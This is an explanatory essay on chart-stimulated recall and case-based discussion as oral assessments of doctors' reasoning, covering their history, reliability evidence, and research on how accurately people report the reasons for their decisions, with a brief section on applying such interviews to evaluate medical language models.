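# Chart-stimulated recall and case-based discussion as ways to examine the reasoning behind AI decisions

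## How examiners question clinicians about their own patients

Chart-stimulated recall (CSR) is an oral assessment of doctors and other clinicians. An examiner reads the record of a patient the clinician has treated, then asks about the decisions in it, such as why the clinician made a particular diagnosis, chose a certain drug, or didn't order a blood test. Regulators use CSR to judge whether a doctor is fit to practise, and teachers use it to give trainees feedback. British doctors have a similar assessment called case-based discussion (CbD). The term "case interview" can cover both, as well as the same kind of questioning of an AI system.

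Examiners have to ask because a record shows a doctor's decisions but very little of the reasoning behind them. Philibert (2018), in *Using Chart Review and Chart-Stimulated Recall for Resident Assessment*, writes that clinical reasoning happens "inside the learner's head". In chart-stimulated recall (CSR), the trainee explains that reasoning aloud. Lang (2019), in *Chart Stimulated Recall*, describes the oral part as a probe of the learner's "underlying thought processes".

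An examiner who hears a good answer might conclude that the doctor knows the medicine or that the decision was defensible. The examiner might go further and conclude that the reasons the doctor gave actually produced the decision, or that the doctor will treat the next similar patient well. An answer that strongly supports one of these conclusions may barely support another.

### The procedure in Alberta

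The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA) regulates doctors in that Canadian province. In its summative assessments, which lead to a judgement on the doctor rather than a lesson, the assessor first reviews 30 charts. Under CPSA's *Chart Stimulated Recall Package*, the assessor then picks 10 of them, preferably ones that raised some concern, and discusses them with the candidate for about two hours, or twelve minutes a chart. This deliberately skewed sample is sensible if the aim is to find out whether apparent problems are real, but it doesn't represent the doctor's ordinary work.

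CPSA runs a second version for doctors who already work in their own practice under a supervisor. The supervisor asks for 5 to 10 charts per visit, covering a broad mix of conditions, including chronic disease. CPSA's *Supervised Practice Assessment* breaks the review of each chart into seven yes-or-no items, including whether the recorded history and examination support the diagnosis, whether the tests support it, and whether the doctor acted on abnormal results and wrote down the dose of each drug. One practical standard for the history and examination is that a colleague could safely take over the patient's care without having to talk to the doctor. The supervisor also looks for mismatches, such as a diagnosis that does not fit the examination findings, and bases the interview questions on the gaps and mismatches in the charts.

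The interview begins with open questions, which CPSA recommends to reduce bias and to hear how the applicant thinks. The first is "Please tell me about this visit." Starting this way also avoids revealing what the examiner thinks was missing. A doctor who is first asked "Why no X-ray?" can build the whole account around the missing X-ray.

The supervisor then works through the diagnosis, tests and referrals, treatment, and follow-up, in that order. For most of these steps, the guide has the supervisor ask which specific features led the doctor to the choice, and then which options the doctor "thought about, deferred or ruled out". The second question is especially useful because doctors seldom write down what they decided against. Two more prompts cover whether anything about the patient or the practice influenced the plan, such as a patient having nobody at home to help or a clinic having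 no laboratory nearby.

Some of the supervisor's questions are about general habits rather than the chart, such as how the doctor finds the answer to a clinical question or how the office handles laboratory results. For these questions, CPSA describes what a strong response contains, for instance that the doctor uses several sources of information. It gives no model answers for questions about a particular visit, and probably could not.

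After the summative interview, the assessor fills in one form per chart, with a short summary of the visit and any concerns that the doctor's explanation did not resolve, but gives no mark. Other users of CSR do give scores, on forms that range from checklists with comment boxes to rating scales. Philibert cautions that high-stakes use depends on the number of cases, how representative they are, and how well the raters are trained.

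The versions differ most in how they handle feedback. For trainees, Philibert suggests a session of 15 to 20 minutes, with feedback limited to three strengths and three areas for improvement. CPSA's supervisors should be ready to advise the doctor throughout the visit. Assessors in British Columbia have a more restrained role. UBC CPD's *Tips for Assessors* (2017), from the University of British Columbia's office for continuing professional development, has them discuss four to six charts, some of which may be chosen for their exemplary record-keeping. They should collect information, not try to convince the candidate of an error. The candidate must co-sign the form and can record disagreement on it. There is a good argument for this restraint in any interview used as evidence, because correcting the doctor on one chart prepares them for questions about the next.

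### An invented interview

The patient, doctor and examiner in this example are invented. The doctor's note describes a 61-year-old man who has had a cough and fever for four days. His temperature is 38.2°C, his breathing rate and blood pressure are normal, and there are crackles at the base of the right lung. The doctor has written "pneumonia", prescribed five days of doxycycline (an antibiotic) and ordered no X-ray. The note contains nothing about follow-up.

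The examiner asks the doctor to describe the visit. The doctor repeats what is in the note and adds that the man looked well and was cross about missing work. Then the examiner asks, "Which signs would make you send a patient with pneumonia to hospital?" The doctor lists confusion, fast breathing, low blood pressure and older age. This question tests knowledge, and anyone who had revised the subject could answer it without meeting the patient.

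An examiner who asks "How would you defend treating him without an X-ray?" is asking for a justification. The doctor replies that the man had none of the danger signs, that fever and crackles made the diagnosis likely enough, and that an X-ray would not have changed the prescription. This is a good answer, but the doctor could have thought of it after treating the patient, so it doesn't show whether these reasons led to the decision.

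To try to learn the actual reasons, the examiner asks, "What was going through your mind when you decided against the X-ray?" The doctor says that it was ten to five on a Friday and the X-ray department had closed. The doctor mentioned none of this when defending the decision a minute earlier. The examiner can check the time of the appointment against the record, but only the doctor can report whether the time affected the decision, and the doctor may be wrong.

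The examiner asks, "If the department had been open, would you have sent him?" This is a counterfactual question, which asks what the doctor would have decided if a fact of the case had been different. The doctor answers, "Probably, yes." That is hard to reconcile with the justification, because an X-ray that could not affect the treatment is hardly worth ordering at any hour. The answer also suggests that the doctor may in future treat patients who come late on a Friday differently from those who come on a Tuesday morning.

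The examiner asks about follow-up last. The doctor remembers telling the man to ring on Monday if he felt no better. The doctor may have said this but didn't write it in the note, so the examiner has to decide how much credit to give for it.

Some examiners would not have asked about the open X-ray department. In British psychiatry, assessors learn to avoid "what if" questions because they hold that CbD is about what the doctor did with this patient, and that hypotheticals turn it into an ordinary oral examination. That objection is fair for a question such as "What if he had been allergic to doxycycline?", which mostly tests knowledge, but it is weaker for one that changes a single fact of the real case to find out whether that fact mattered.

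### What the questions add to the chart

The best evidence on what interviews add to the chart comes from research, where no doctor's licence is at stake. Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley (2017), in *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall*, found eight studies that had used CSR to investigate decisions in primary care, most of them about why doctors do or do not follow guidelines. In seven of the eight, the interviews revealed influences that the doctors had not recorded, including symptoms, pressure from the patient, long acquaintance with the patient, and the doctor's private opinion of the guideline.

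One of the eight allows a direct comparison of chart audit and interview. In Calgary, Jennett and colleagues sent a standardised patient (a person trained to present a set problem) to family doctors. The doctors knew to expect such a visit, but not who the patient would be or what the complaint would be. The researchers then audited the chart and also used it to interview the doctor. The interviews revealed several influences on the doctors' decisions that the audits did not, from the characteristics of the patient to the workings of the health system.

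The chart also improves the discussion. Some studies began with general questions about the doctor's practice and then moved on to particular charts. The obstacles doctors named in the general part were often hard to find in their actual cases. They mentioned others, such as forgetfulness, only once the chart was in front of them. Sinnott and colleagues attribute the chart's usefulness to encoding specificity, the principle from memory research that people remember an event better when information that was present at the time is present again at recall. That is a reasonable guess, though none of the eight studies offered a theory of why CSR works.

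A chart does not fully restore a doctor's memory of a visit, however. In one of the American studies, on prostate cancer screening, the interviewers used visits from the previous two weeks and still had to drop multiple charts because the doctors could not recall whether they had discussed screening with the patient. Jennett and colleagues found doctors who said they had done things they had not. Sinnott and colleagues identify the main danger as inaccurate post-hoc rationalisation, in which a doctor who no longer remembers the thinking behind a decision supplies an explanation that makes sense, and does so more readily if the interviewer is another clinician. Every answer in a CSR interview comes after the decision, and the format has no built-in way to distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

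The two obvious alternatives to CSR are the think-aloud method and the vignette. In the think-aloud method, doctors voice every thought while making a decision. This may give more valid information than CSR because it happens in real time, but it slows doctors down, intrudes on the consultation and can interfere with the thinking it is meant to capture. A vignette is a written description of an invented patient. Every doctor can answer the same vignette, and the researcher can change one detail at a time, but doctors may not treat a real patient the way they treat one on paper.

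### Real patients and staged ones

American specialty boards, which certify doctors as specialists, have faced the same trade-off in their examinations. *A Comparison of Physician, Resident, and Student Performance* (Lindenfeld, 1979) describes the early history of the oral examination. Candidates originally examined two or more real patients while examiners watched, then discussed their findings with the examiners. This format ended in 1963, partly because the marks were unreliable. They were meant to measure only the candidate's competence, but they varied with how difficult the patient's problem was and how much the examiner expected. It was also getting harder to find patients willing to be examined repeatedly.

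An oral interview replaced the bedside examination, and some boards later added simulations in which trained people played the patients. Emergency medicine, then a new specialty, included simulated encounters in its certification examination from the start. Staged cases let every candidate see the same patients, so no one fails because they were assigned a harder one. But they omit the particulars of the doctor's own work, such as the patients who actually come, a closed X-ray department or a note written in a hurry. They also record what a doctor does in front of an examiner, whereas chart-stimulated recall (CSR) starts from something the doctor did when no examiner was there.

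CSR came out of emergency medicine, and it can be seen as a way to bring real patients back into the examination without having them in the room. The American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM) wanted a way to re-examine doctors who were already certified, and Sinnott and colleagues date the use of CSR to the early 1980s. ABEM's *Research Bibliography* lists a 1984 article by Huang, subtitled "a new approach for evaluating clinical competency", and a 1987 report by Munger and Reinhart on a field trial of several recertification methods. ABEM did not offer recertification until 1989, so CSR was a research project for some years before there was a programme to use it in. *Defining the effect and mediators of two knowledge translation strategies*, a study protocol on rehabilitation, instead credits McMaster University in Canada with inventing CSR, but the dates of the ABEM papers make the American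 origin more likely.

The board still uses staged cases for first certification. *Validity Evidence for the New American Board of Emergency Medicine Certifying Examination* (2026) describes an in-person test made up of objective structured clinical examinations, in which candidates work through set tasks, including cases focused on communication and assessments of practical procedures.

Canadian regulators and researchers adopted CSR to assess doctors already in practice, and Alberta and British Columbia still use it. Britain's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, adapted the North American work for its assessments of doctors' performance. The method then spread to ordinary training, especially the foundation programme, the two years after medical school.

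In the programme's early years, CbD was a graded assessment. The trainee brought two sets of notes, a senior doctor chose one, and they discussed an entry the trainee had written. The senior doctor then scored the trainee on a six-point scale under headings such as clinical assessment and follow-up. The scores helped determine whether the trainee moved on to the next stage.

The 2012 curriculum removed grades from CbD and renamed it a "supervised learning event". In the foreword to *The Foundation Programme Curriculum 2012* (2014), John Collins, who had chaired a review of the programme, welcomed tools that now offered immediate feedback "rather than acting as a component of overall assessment". The conversation hardly changed. Under *Case-based discussion (CBD)*, the guidance for foundation doctors and their trainers, the trainee ideally still selects two records, the trainer picks one,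 and the event takes about 20 minutes, including feedback. But the trainer now records the feedback solely for the trainee's benefit. Supervisors still monitor participation. Health Education England's *Supervised learning events (SLEs)* recommends at least two CbDs in each four-month placement, and the supervisor's final report draws on how the trainee engaged with the process.

Two doctors could therefore answer nearly identical questions under very different conditions. In Alberta the assessor picks the charts, preferably those that raise concerns, and the doctor has a lot to lose. A British trainee chooses which two cases to bring and is not graded. The trainee would probably be more open about a bad reason for a decision, but also less likely to bring a case that involved one.

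### Language models, and why their evaluators look to medicine

Some researchers who evaluate medical AI have begun to borrow methods that the medical profession uses to examine doctors.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give useful replies. It writes an answer one small piece at a time, basing each piece on its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, any documents the user has supplied, the conversation so far, and what the model has already written.

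Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like working notes and becomes part of the context from which the model produces its answer. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer. For example, if a doctor pastes in the note on the man with pneumonia, the model recommends doxycycline, and the doctor asks why it did not recommend amoxicillin, the reply is a post-hoc explanation. A reasoning trace resembles a doctor's thinking aloud in its timing, while a post-hoc explanation resembles an answer in a CSR interview. The timing does not establish that either text is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what drove the model's answer.

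*Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for borrowing from medicine. It imagines a medical practice hiring a junior doctor, "Dr. A.I.", who has excellent results in the American licensing examination. No sensible practice would hire on exam results alone, yet most evaluation of medical AI has consisted of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions often taken from such examinations.

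Their first objection is that a total score does not explain failures. They cite GPT-4, a 2023 model, which reached the pass mark on Japanese licensing examinations, while language models in the same research sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose. Newer models are far stronger, but a total still doesn't show which questions they got wrong or how badly. It also doesn't predict what a model will do in a single new case, particularly on a task that the benchmark never covered. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory.

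Sun and colleagues propose borrowing from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and traits. Evaluators would identify constructs, the underlying abilities that explain performance across many tasks, and test for those. Statistics can help to find them. In one analysis of language models on 27 tasks, three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variation in performance. Medical experts can also specify constructs based on good practice. For AMIE, Google's system for conversations with patients, evaluators based their rating criteria partly on the practical examination that British medical students take, and patient actors and specialists applied the criteria.

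Psychometrics also offers alternatives to the question paper, including practical, observational and interactive assessments. Sun and colleagues argue that these formats suffer less from leaked questions because they have no standard answers to leak. They do not discuss CSR, but it would fit their list, and it would be very hard to leak because the interview is about an answer the model has only just given.

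They hope that this kind of evaluation will eventually show where human oversight is needed. Staff would accept the system's output where the evaluation predicts clear success, reject it where it predicts failure, and check only the borderline cases themselves. Oversight would then depend heavily on the measurements. Sun and colleagues warn that a construct developed for people may not fully map onto an AI system, and that evaluators who apply human tests directly risk treating the system as if it were a person. This warning applies especially to case interviews. When a doctor explains a prescription well, an examiner can use long experience of other doctors to decide how much weight to give the explanation, but none of that experience came from questioning language models.

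## What a score from a case interview shows

Examiners have questioned doctors about their own charts since the early 1980s, long enough for researchers to test whether the marks are consistent and whether better doctors get higher ones. The results are fairly encouraging, but how much they prove depends on what somebody wants to conclude from a mark. There are four possible inferences:

- Knowledge: the doctor has the medical facts that the case calls for and can apply them to a patient like this one.
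- Justification: the decision was reasonable by the standards of the profession, given what the doctor knew or could have found out at the time.
- Process: the reasons the doctor gives in the interview are the ones that produced the decision, so that without them the doctor would probably have done something else.
- Future conduct: the doctor will decide in the same way when similar patients come in.

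In an invented example, a doctor sees a 67-year-old man with gout in his big toe. Naproxen and colchicine are both standard treatments for a gout attack. The doctor has no view about which would suit the man better, but remembers that colchicine worked for another patient the week before, and prescribes a short, low-dose course of it without opening his blood results. Three weeks later, an examiner picks the chart. The doctor reads it before the interview and notices that the man has moderately reduced kidney function and takes ramipril, a blood pressure drug. Naproxen can damage the kidneys, and ramipril adds to the risk. When the examiner asks why the man got colchicine, the doctor cites his kidney function, which the doctor had not checked before prescribing.

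The answer deserves a good mark. It is strong evidence of knowledge, because the doctor spotted the danger without help. The decision was also justifiable, since the blood result was on file and counted against naproxen. But the man's kidneys did not influence the choice. If naproxen had worked for last week's patient, the doctor would have prescribed it to this man too. The doctor may well prescribe it to the next patient with bad kidneys.

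The doctor may sincerely remember thinking about the kidneys. Another doctor who had actually checked the blood result first would give the same answer and get the same mark. To tell the two apart, the examiner would need evidence from outside the interview, such as the log that many electronic record systems keep of who opened which page and when.

One of these inferences can also hold when another fails. An experienced doctor may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill, rightly send her to hospital, and then struggle to name the signs. The interview goes badly, even though the decision was justified and the doctor will probably make it again. In the pneumonia case, the closed X-ray department was a poor justification but a fairly believable account of how the decision was made, because people seldom invent reasons that make them look worse.

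### Whether better doctors get higher scores

One way to test an assessment is to give it to groups of doctors who ought to differ in ability. *Competency assessment of primary care physicians as part of a peer review program* (Norman, Davis, Lamb and colleagues, 1993) tested three groups of primary care doctors in Ontario. Of these doctors, 26 were reference physicians drawn at random from the Hamilton area, 20 were volunteers, and 37 had been referred by the licensing body after a disciplinary hearing or a peer review. The assessment used CSR alongside standardised patients, structured oral examinations, an objective structured clinical examination and a multiple-choice paper.

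All five methods separated the groups, with reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.91. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between doctors rather than from which case or examiner they happened to get. The range covers all five methods, so it doesn't give the reliability of CSR alone.

The mix of doctors probably also raised the reliability. Reliability rises when the people taking a test differ widely, because the same amount of error is then smaller relative to the differences between them. Of these 83 doctors, 37 were there because somebody had already worried about their work. The same tests would probably look less reliable among ordinary family doctors, most of whom are competent.

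Norman and colleagues also found that a doctor's final category was associated with age, certification in family medicine, and whether the doctor had graduated in Canada or abroad. These associations may reflect real differences in skill, but part of the pattern could also arise if foreign graduates lost marks for hesitating in English.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. In American emergency medicine, Maatsch, Huang and Downing (1984) found that CSR scores were related to results in the specialty board's examinations. In Britain, Davies, Archer, Southgate and colleagues (2009) found that trainees' CbD scores rose between the first and second halves of the year, as they should if the trainees were learning and the scores measured it. This rise is weaker evidence than the Ontario comparison. Trainees also get used to the format, and assessors may give higher marks because they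 expect progress.

### Why one case is not enough

A doctor who manages chest pain well may be poor with rashes. Even within one subject, some patients are much harder than others and some examiners are stricter. The score from a single interview reflects all of these factors as well as the doctor's general ability, and the obvious remedy is to average over several cases.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the benefit of doing so. Call the reliability of a single case *r*. If the total variation in single-case scores is 1, then *r* of it comes from lasting differences between doctors and the remaining 1 − *r* is error. Averaging over *k* cases leaves the differences between doctors alone and divides the error by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which rearranges to the usual form:

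R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose that one case has a reliability of 0.30, an invented but plausible figure. With four cases, R is 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63. With eight, it is 2.4 / 3.1, or 0.77. With ten, it is 0.81, just above the 0.8 that assessors commonly want before they use a score to decide somebody's career. Returns diminish quickly, since going from one case to four adds 0.33 and going from eight to sixteen adds only 0.10.

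Davies and colleagues concluded that CbD needs four cases, and preferably eight, for good reliability. The results were much less reassuring in a later paper by Nair, Moonen-van Loon and colleagues (2017), *Composite reliability of workplace-based assessment of international medical graduates*. It analysed the marks of 142 doctors who had qualified abroad and were seeking certification in Australia. Over five years, 99 assessors marked them in 970 CbDs, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 4 is the lowest satisfactory mark.

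Nair and colleagues relied mainly on the standard error of measurement rather than a reliability coefficient. The standard error is roughly how far a doctor's average mark tends to be from the average they would get over an unlimited number of cases. Nair and colleagues wanted to be 95% confident of each average to within half a point either way, which requires a standard error of 0.26 (0.5 divided by 1.96). With CbD alone, that took 32 discussions per doctor.

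The programme required only five CbDs. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the average of five has a standard error of about 0.66, or a margin of 1.3 points either way. A doctor who averages 5 could have a true score anywhere from 3.7, just short of satisfactory, to 6.3.

The figures of eight and 32 are not directly comparable, because British assessors used a six-point scale, the doctors were at different stages, and Nair and colleagues set a demanding standard of precision. Still, the Australian figure is a reason not to treat a handful of case interviews as a measurement of an individual doctor.

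Nair and colleagues solved this by combining methods. Each doctor also had 12 mini-clinical evaluation exercises, in which an assessor watches the doctor with a real patient. With the best weighting, these and the five CbDs brought the standard error down to 0.33, which was still too high. Adding ratings from six of the doctor's colleagues reduced it to 0.24. Their first version of the analysis (2016) gave much more favourable figures, but the journal retracted it because of a calculation error.

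The combined score is precise enough, but it no longer mainly measures how well a doctor explains decisions. Colleagues' ratings of the doctor's day-to-day work contributed most to its reliability. The precision of the combined score therefore doesn't show that the doctor's reasoning was measured precisely.

Doing more interviews instead takes a lot of time. Lang puts the evaluator's time at 25 to 35 minutes per encounter, including chart review and feedback, or 13 to 19 hours for 32 encounters. She also says the number of CSR encounters needed for a high-stakes decision is unknown. *A Case for Caution* (Reddy, Endo and colleagues, 2015) calculates the interview time for an average American training programme in internal medicine. Three 20-minute interviews a year for each of its 64 residents take 64 hours, not counting preparation or feedback. At a single-case reliability of 0.30, those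 three interviews would give each resident a score with a reliability of only 0.56.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent from case to case. If one strict examiner does all ten interviews, the average still reflects that strictness. If the assessor chooses charts because they look worrying, as Alberta's regulator prefers, adding more such charts gives a steadier estimate of the doctor's performance on worrying charts only. And if a doctor can give a convincing reason for any decision, ten interviews will measure that skill very reliably, but not necessarily the reasoning behind the decisions.

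### Examiners, charts and other sources of error

Examiners disagree about charts even before the interview begins. In Quebec, the law requires the licensing authority to assess practising doctors whether or not they volunteer. There, Goulet, Jacques, Gagnon and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of family physicians' performance using patient charts*, randomly selected 25 family doctors from a pool of about 300, and then 25 to 40 charts for each doctor. Random selection avoids the hand-picked charts of an ordinary CSR.

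Reviewers who had only the charts reached a kappa between 0.44 and 0.56. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two reviewers would agree on half the charts by chance and actually agree on three-quarters, they have achieved half of the possible improvement over chance, so kappa is 0.5. These reviewers therefore agreed moderately well, but not well enough to rely much on one reviewer's opinion.

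Goulet and colleagues compared ratings from the chart alone with ratings from the chart plus an interview. The two matched for 81% of ratings of diagnostic accuracy, 75% for chart keeping, 74% for the treatment plan and 69% for clinical investigation. They concluded that chart review alone misses important information about the quality of care.

That is probably right, but the figure for chart keeping is grounds for some caution. An interview can't change what is on the page, though it can show that the doctor did something without recording it, which is a fair reason to change the rating. Still, if ratings of the page itself differed a quarter of the time, some of the differences in the other ratings probably come from the ordinary inconsistency of reviewers whose kappa is about 0.5. These percentages also don't measure whether two interviewers would agree with each other.

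*Preliminary Validity Evidence for a Milestones-Based Rating Scale for Chart-Stimulated Recall* (Reddy, Tekian and colleagues, 2018) examines agreement between people marking CSR. It compares a standard rating scale, with little description of what each mark means, to one that describes the performance expected at each stage of training. Agreement between raters was 0.51 on the standard scale and 0.61 on the detailed one. The paper calls the improvement significant but not substantial, and it varied from item to item.

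*A Case for Caution* has the fullest list of possible problems with a CSR score. Some come from sampling too little of the ability being tested. There may be too few cases, or a resident may choose easy ones. Another resident may bring a very hard case to get advice and score badly because of it. Open questions are also a problem because each answer shapes the next question, so two residents with the same case can be asked different questions.

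Irrelevant factors can also affect the score. A resident working in a second language may answer slowly, and the examiner may mistake this for weak reasoning. An aggressive examiner can make a resident nervous, which can look like ignorance. Residents do worse after a night shift, and the time since the patient's visit varies from one interview to the next. The examiner may have biases about sex, race or age.

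The examiner's own medical habits also affect the interview. If the patient was short of breath, a cardiologist may steer the questions towards heart failure and a lung specialist towards emphysema. An examiner whose knowledge is out of date may mark down an answer better than their own. If the notes are bad, discussing them can also take up so much of the interview that it becomes a test of record-keeping.

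Reddy and colleagues conclude that these problems make CSR unsuitable as the only measure in a high-stakes decision, though they think it is useful as one source among several. This seems right, and the Australian figures from two years later support it.

The wider literature adds little. A 2015 systematic review of chart-stimulated recall and case-based discussion as assessments of trainees found only seven eligible studies. Four were qualitative, and three were observational with no comparison group. Their estimates of how many cases a reliable score requires differed, and none had evaluated whether the interviews covered what they should. Trainees and assessors liked the method, but the review found no compelling evidence for using patients' charts to assess trainees.

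A more recent scoping review, *Utility of Case-Based Discussions as Workplace Based Assessments in Medical Training*, was broader and included 41 original studies and three systematic reviews. Validity varied, and was highest in some studies whose forms described the behaviour required for each mark. Protected time and engaged assessors also helped. The review found moderate evidence that CbD changes learners' attitudes and some evidence that it improves their clinical reasoning. These benefits are good reasons to keep using the discussions in training, but they don't show that the scores are accurate.

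### Good scores and true reasons

All the problems on Reddy and colleagues' list could distort a judgement of the doctor's ability. The list omits the possibility that a fluent, well-informed doctor gives reasons that had no part in the decision. The nearest item is the time since the doctor saw the patient. This omission may not matter much to an examiner who only wants to know whether the doctor is competent, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know why the doctor made that decision.

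If every doctor in the Ontario study had forgotten the thinking behind their decisions and made up the best explanation they could from the chart, CSR would still have separated the groups. The reference physicians presumably knew more medicine on average, so they would have made up better explanations than the referred doctors. The scores would still have been consistent from chart to chart, because a doctor who is good at constructing explanations can do it on most charts. They would also have correlated with scores on the other tests, since medical knowledge helps with all of them.

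The findings can't show whether the doctors' reasons were real or made up afterwards, because they would look much the same either way. The multiple-choice test also separated the groups, without asking anyone why they had treated a patient in a particular way.

A score gives some evidence of how the doctor reached the decision, mostly when it is low, because a doctor can't have acted on knowledge they didn't have. If the doctor in the gout case had been unable to say what naproxen does to the kidneys, the examiner could be fairly sure that worry about the kidneys did not lead to the prescription. A good answer shows only that the doctor knew of the reason by the time of the interview. It makes that reason somewhat more likely to have been the real one, but last week's patient could still have prompted the prescription.

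Researchers can't record a doctor's reasons, but they can record what a clinician does and compare it with what the clinician later reports. Becker-Haimes, Marcus and colleagues (2022) did this with 126 therapists from 27 community mental health agencies in *A Randomized Trial to Identify Accurate Measurement Methods for Adherence to Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy*. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a talking treatment with a defined set of techniques, and the researchers examined how far the therapists had used them with their young clients, whose average age was 13.

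The researchers randomly assigned the therapists to three ways of measuring this: 41 filled in a questionnaire about their sessions, 42 had a CSR interview with the client's chart available, and 43 acted out what they had done in a role-play. Each therapist did this for up to three sessions with different clients, and the researchers scored audio recordings of the same sessions for comparison.

The CSR interviews and the questionnaires both overestimated how closely the therapists had followed CBT. They did so on all three measures: the highest-rated technique in a session, the average across techniques, and the number of techniques used. The role-play scores did not differ detectably from the scores from the recordings, although with 43 therapists the trial could have missed a small difference.

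The trial's protocol, *A randomized trial to identify accurate and cost-effective fidelity measurement methods*, gives three reasons why therapists' questionnaires might be wrong. Therapists may not understand the technical terms, they may want to appear to be doing the right thing, and they may forget what happened in a session after seeing many other clients. An interviewer can explain the terms and a chart can help therapists remember the session, but neither does much about their wish to look good.

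The trial concerned actions, so it is only indirect evidence about reasons. But actions should be easier to report, because the client sees them and the chart usually contains some trace of them. If clinicians overstate what they did even with the chart in front of them, an examiner has little basis for assuming that they report their reasons more accurately.

The finding also complicates a claim by teachers of CbD in British psychiatry, who place it near the top of Miller's pyramid. The pyramid ranks assessments by whether they test what a doctor knows, what the doctor can show or, at the top, what the doctor actually does. But much of the evidence in a CbD is the doctor's own account of what happened, which the examiner can check only where the notes record it.

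The evidence that scores predict future conduct is even weaker. The Ontario study compared scores with problems the doctors had already had, and a link with past problems is only a modest reason to expect one with future problems. The result for role-play suggests that watching a clinician handle a fresh case may be a better way to learn what the clinician tends to do than asking about an old one. A fair test would follow doctors for years after the interview and compare their scores with how their patients fared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether doctors who qualify through workplace assessment turn out differently in the long run from those who pass the traditional examination.

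## How accurately people report the reasons for their decisions

Researchers could check the therapists' reports against recordings, but psychologists who study reasons have to change one feature of a situation, see whether the change affects what people choose, and then ask them why they chose as they did. If the feature made a difference and nobody mentions it, the explanations have left out a cause.

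### The stocking experiment

The best-known case against self-report comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argue for three claims:

1. People often can't report accurately how something affected their judgement or choice. Sometimes they don't even notice that their opinion has changed.
2. When somebody asks them for a reason, they may not consult any memory of how they decided. Instead, they judge which causes would be plausible, using theories about behaviour that they share with everybody around them.
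3. Their reports are sometimes right, but only because the plausible cause happened to be the real one.

The most famous evidence for the first claim comes from a study in which Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to wait until they have seen everything before choosing. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

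Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. They also chose the situations in their experiments largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so the results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

The second and third claims are about where the reports come from, so they need a different kind of evidence. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant and then said how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who never saw the application said how such facts would influence them.

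For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the facts, where 1 would be a perfect match. The observers did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the women's reports correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the true effects, and the observers were about equally inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. The person must show privileged access, meaning information about their own decision that an outsider lacks.

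This is a good test, but the experiment applies it weakly. Each correlation compares group averages across only five facts. If one woman cared a lot about the spilled coffee and another didn't care at all, and both said so, averaging would hide their accuracy.

### When verbal reports can be trusted

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their model, people can report whatever they are paying attention to, because it is briefly in short-term memory. Some of it then passes into long-term memory, and they may or may not be able to recall it later. If a researcher asks about something they never paid attention to, they have to infer an answer, which can easily be wrong.

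Thinking aloud should therefore be the safest method, as long as people only say what is already on their minds. The evidence for this is fairly strong. In one card-sorting experiment, people stated the rule they were following before placing each card. Their placements matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

The wording of the question also matters. If an examiner asks the doctor in the gout case, "Did you consider his kidneys?", the doctor can say yes without remembering anything. An answer such as "I opened his bloods, saw the kidney result and gave up on naproxen" would be better evidence if the examiner had only asked the doctor to describe the visit. Ericsson and Simon make the same point about people solving puzzles. An unprompted, specific account is harder to produce without a memory of the event, though a doctor who has just reread the chart could still do it.

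Ericsson and Simon accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's data but object to the questions participants were asked. In one study, an experimenter told people that they had tolerated more electric shock than average and asked why. They could not have remembered the answer, because they had never compared themselves with anyone while taking the shocks. Other studies asked people how they would have reacted to a story with a passage missing, which they could not have remembered either. Ericsson and Simon add that many of the questions came too late. That objection is weaker for the stocking study, because the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as the shopper announced a choice. The better reply is that the shoppers probably never thought about the stockings' position, so the model predicts that they would fail to report it.

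The two sides partly agree. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon point out that, under their model, these are exactly the things people should be able to report. Neither side thinks that people can reliably identify a cause they never noticed.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical defence of the shoppers, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning and with looking back. On this view, a shopper who reports feeling the fabrics and finding the last pair the smoothest might be right about the decision and ignorant only of why that pair seemed smoothest. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it is not much help to an examiner, because the process inference is about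 causes and the doctor always makes the report by looking back.

Experts may also have less to report than beginners, because the steps of a task become automatic with practice and drop out of attention. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which clinical psychologists took two or three times as long to make judgements when they had to explain them, and explaining seemed to change how they weighed the information. A senior doctor who decides at a glance may therefore remember no steps, and pressing for them may only produce a theory of how the decision was made.

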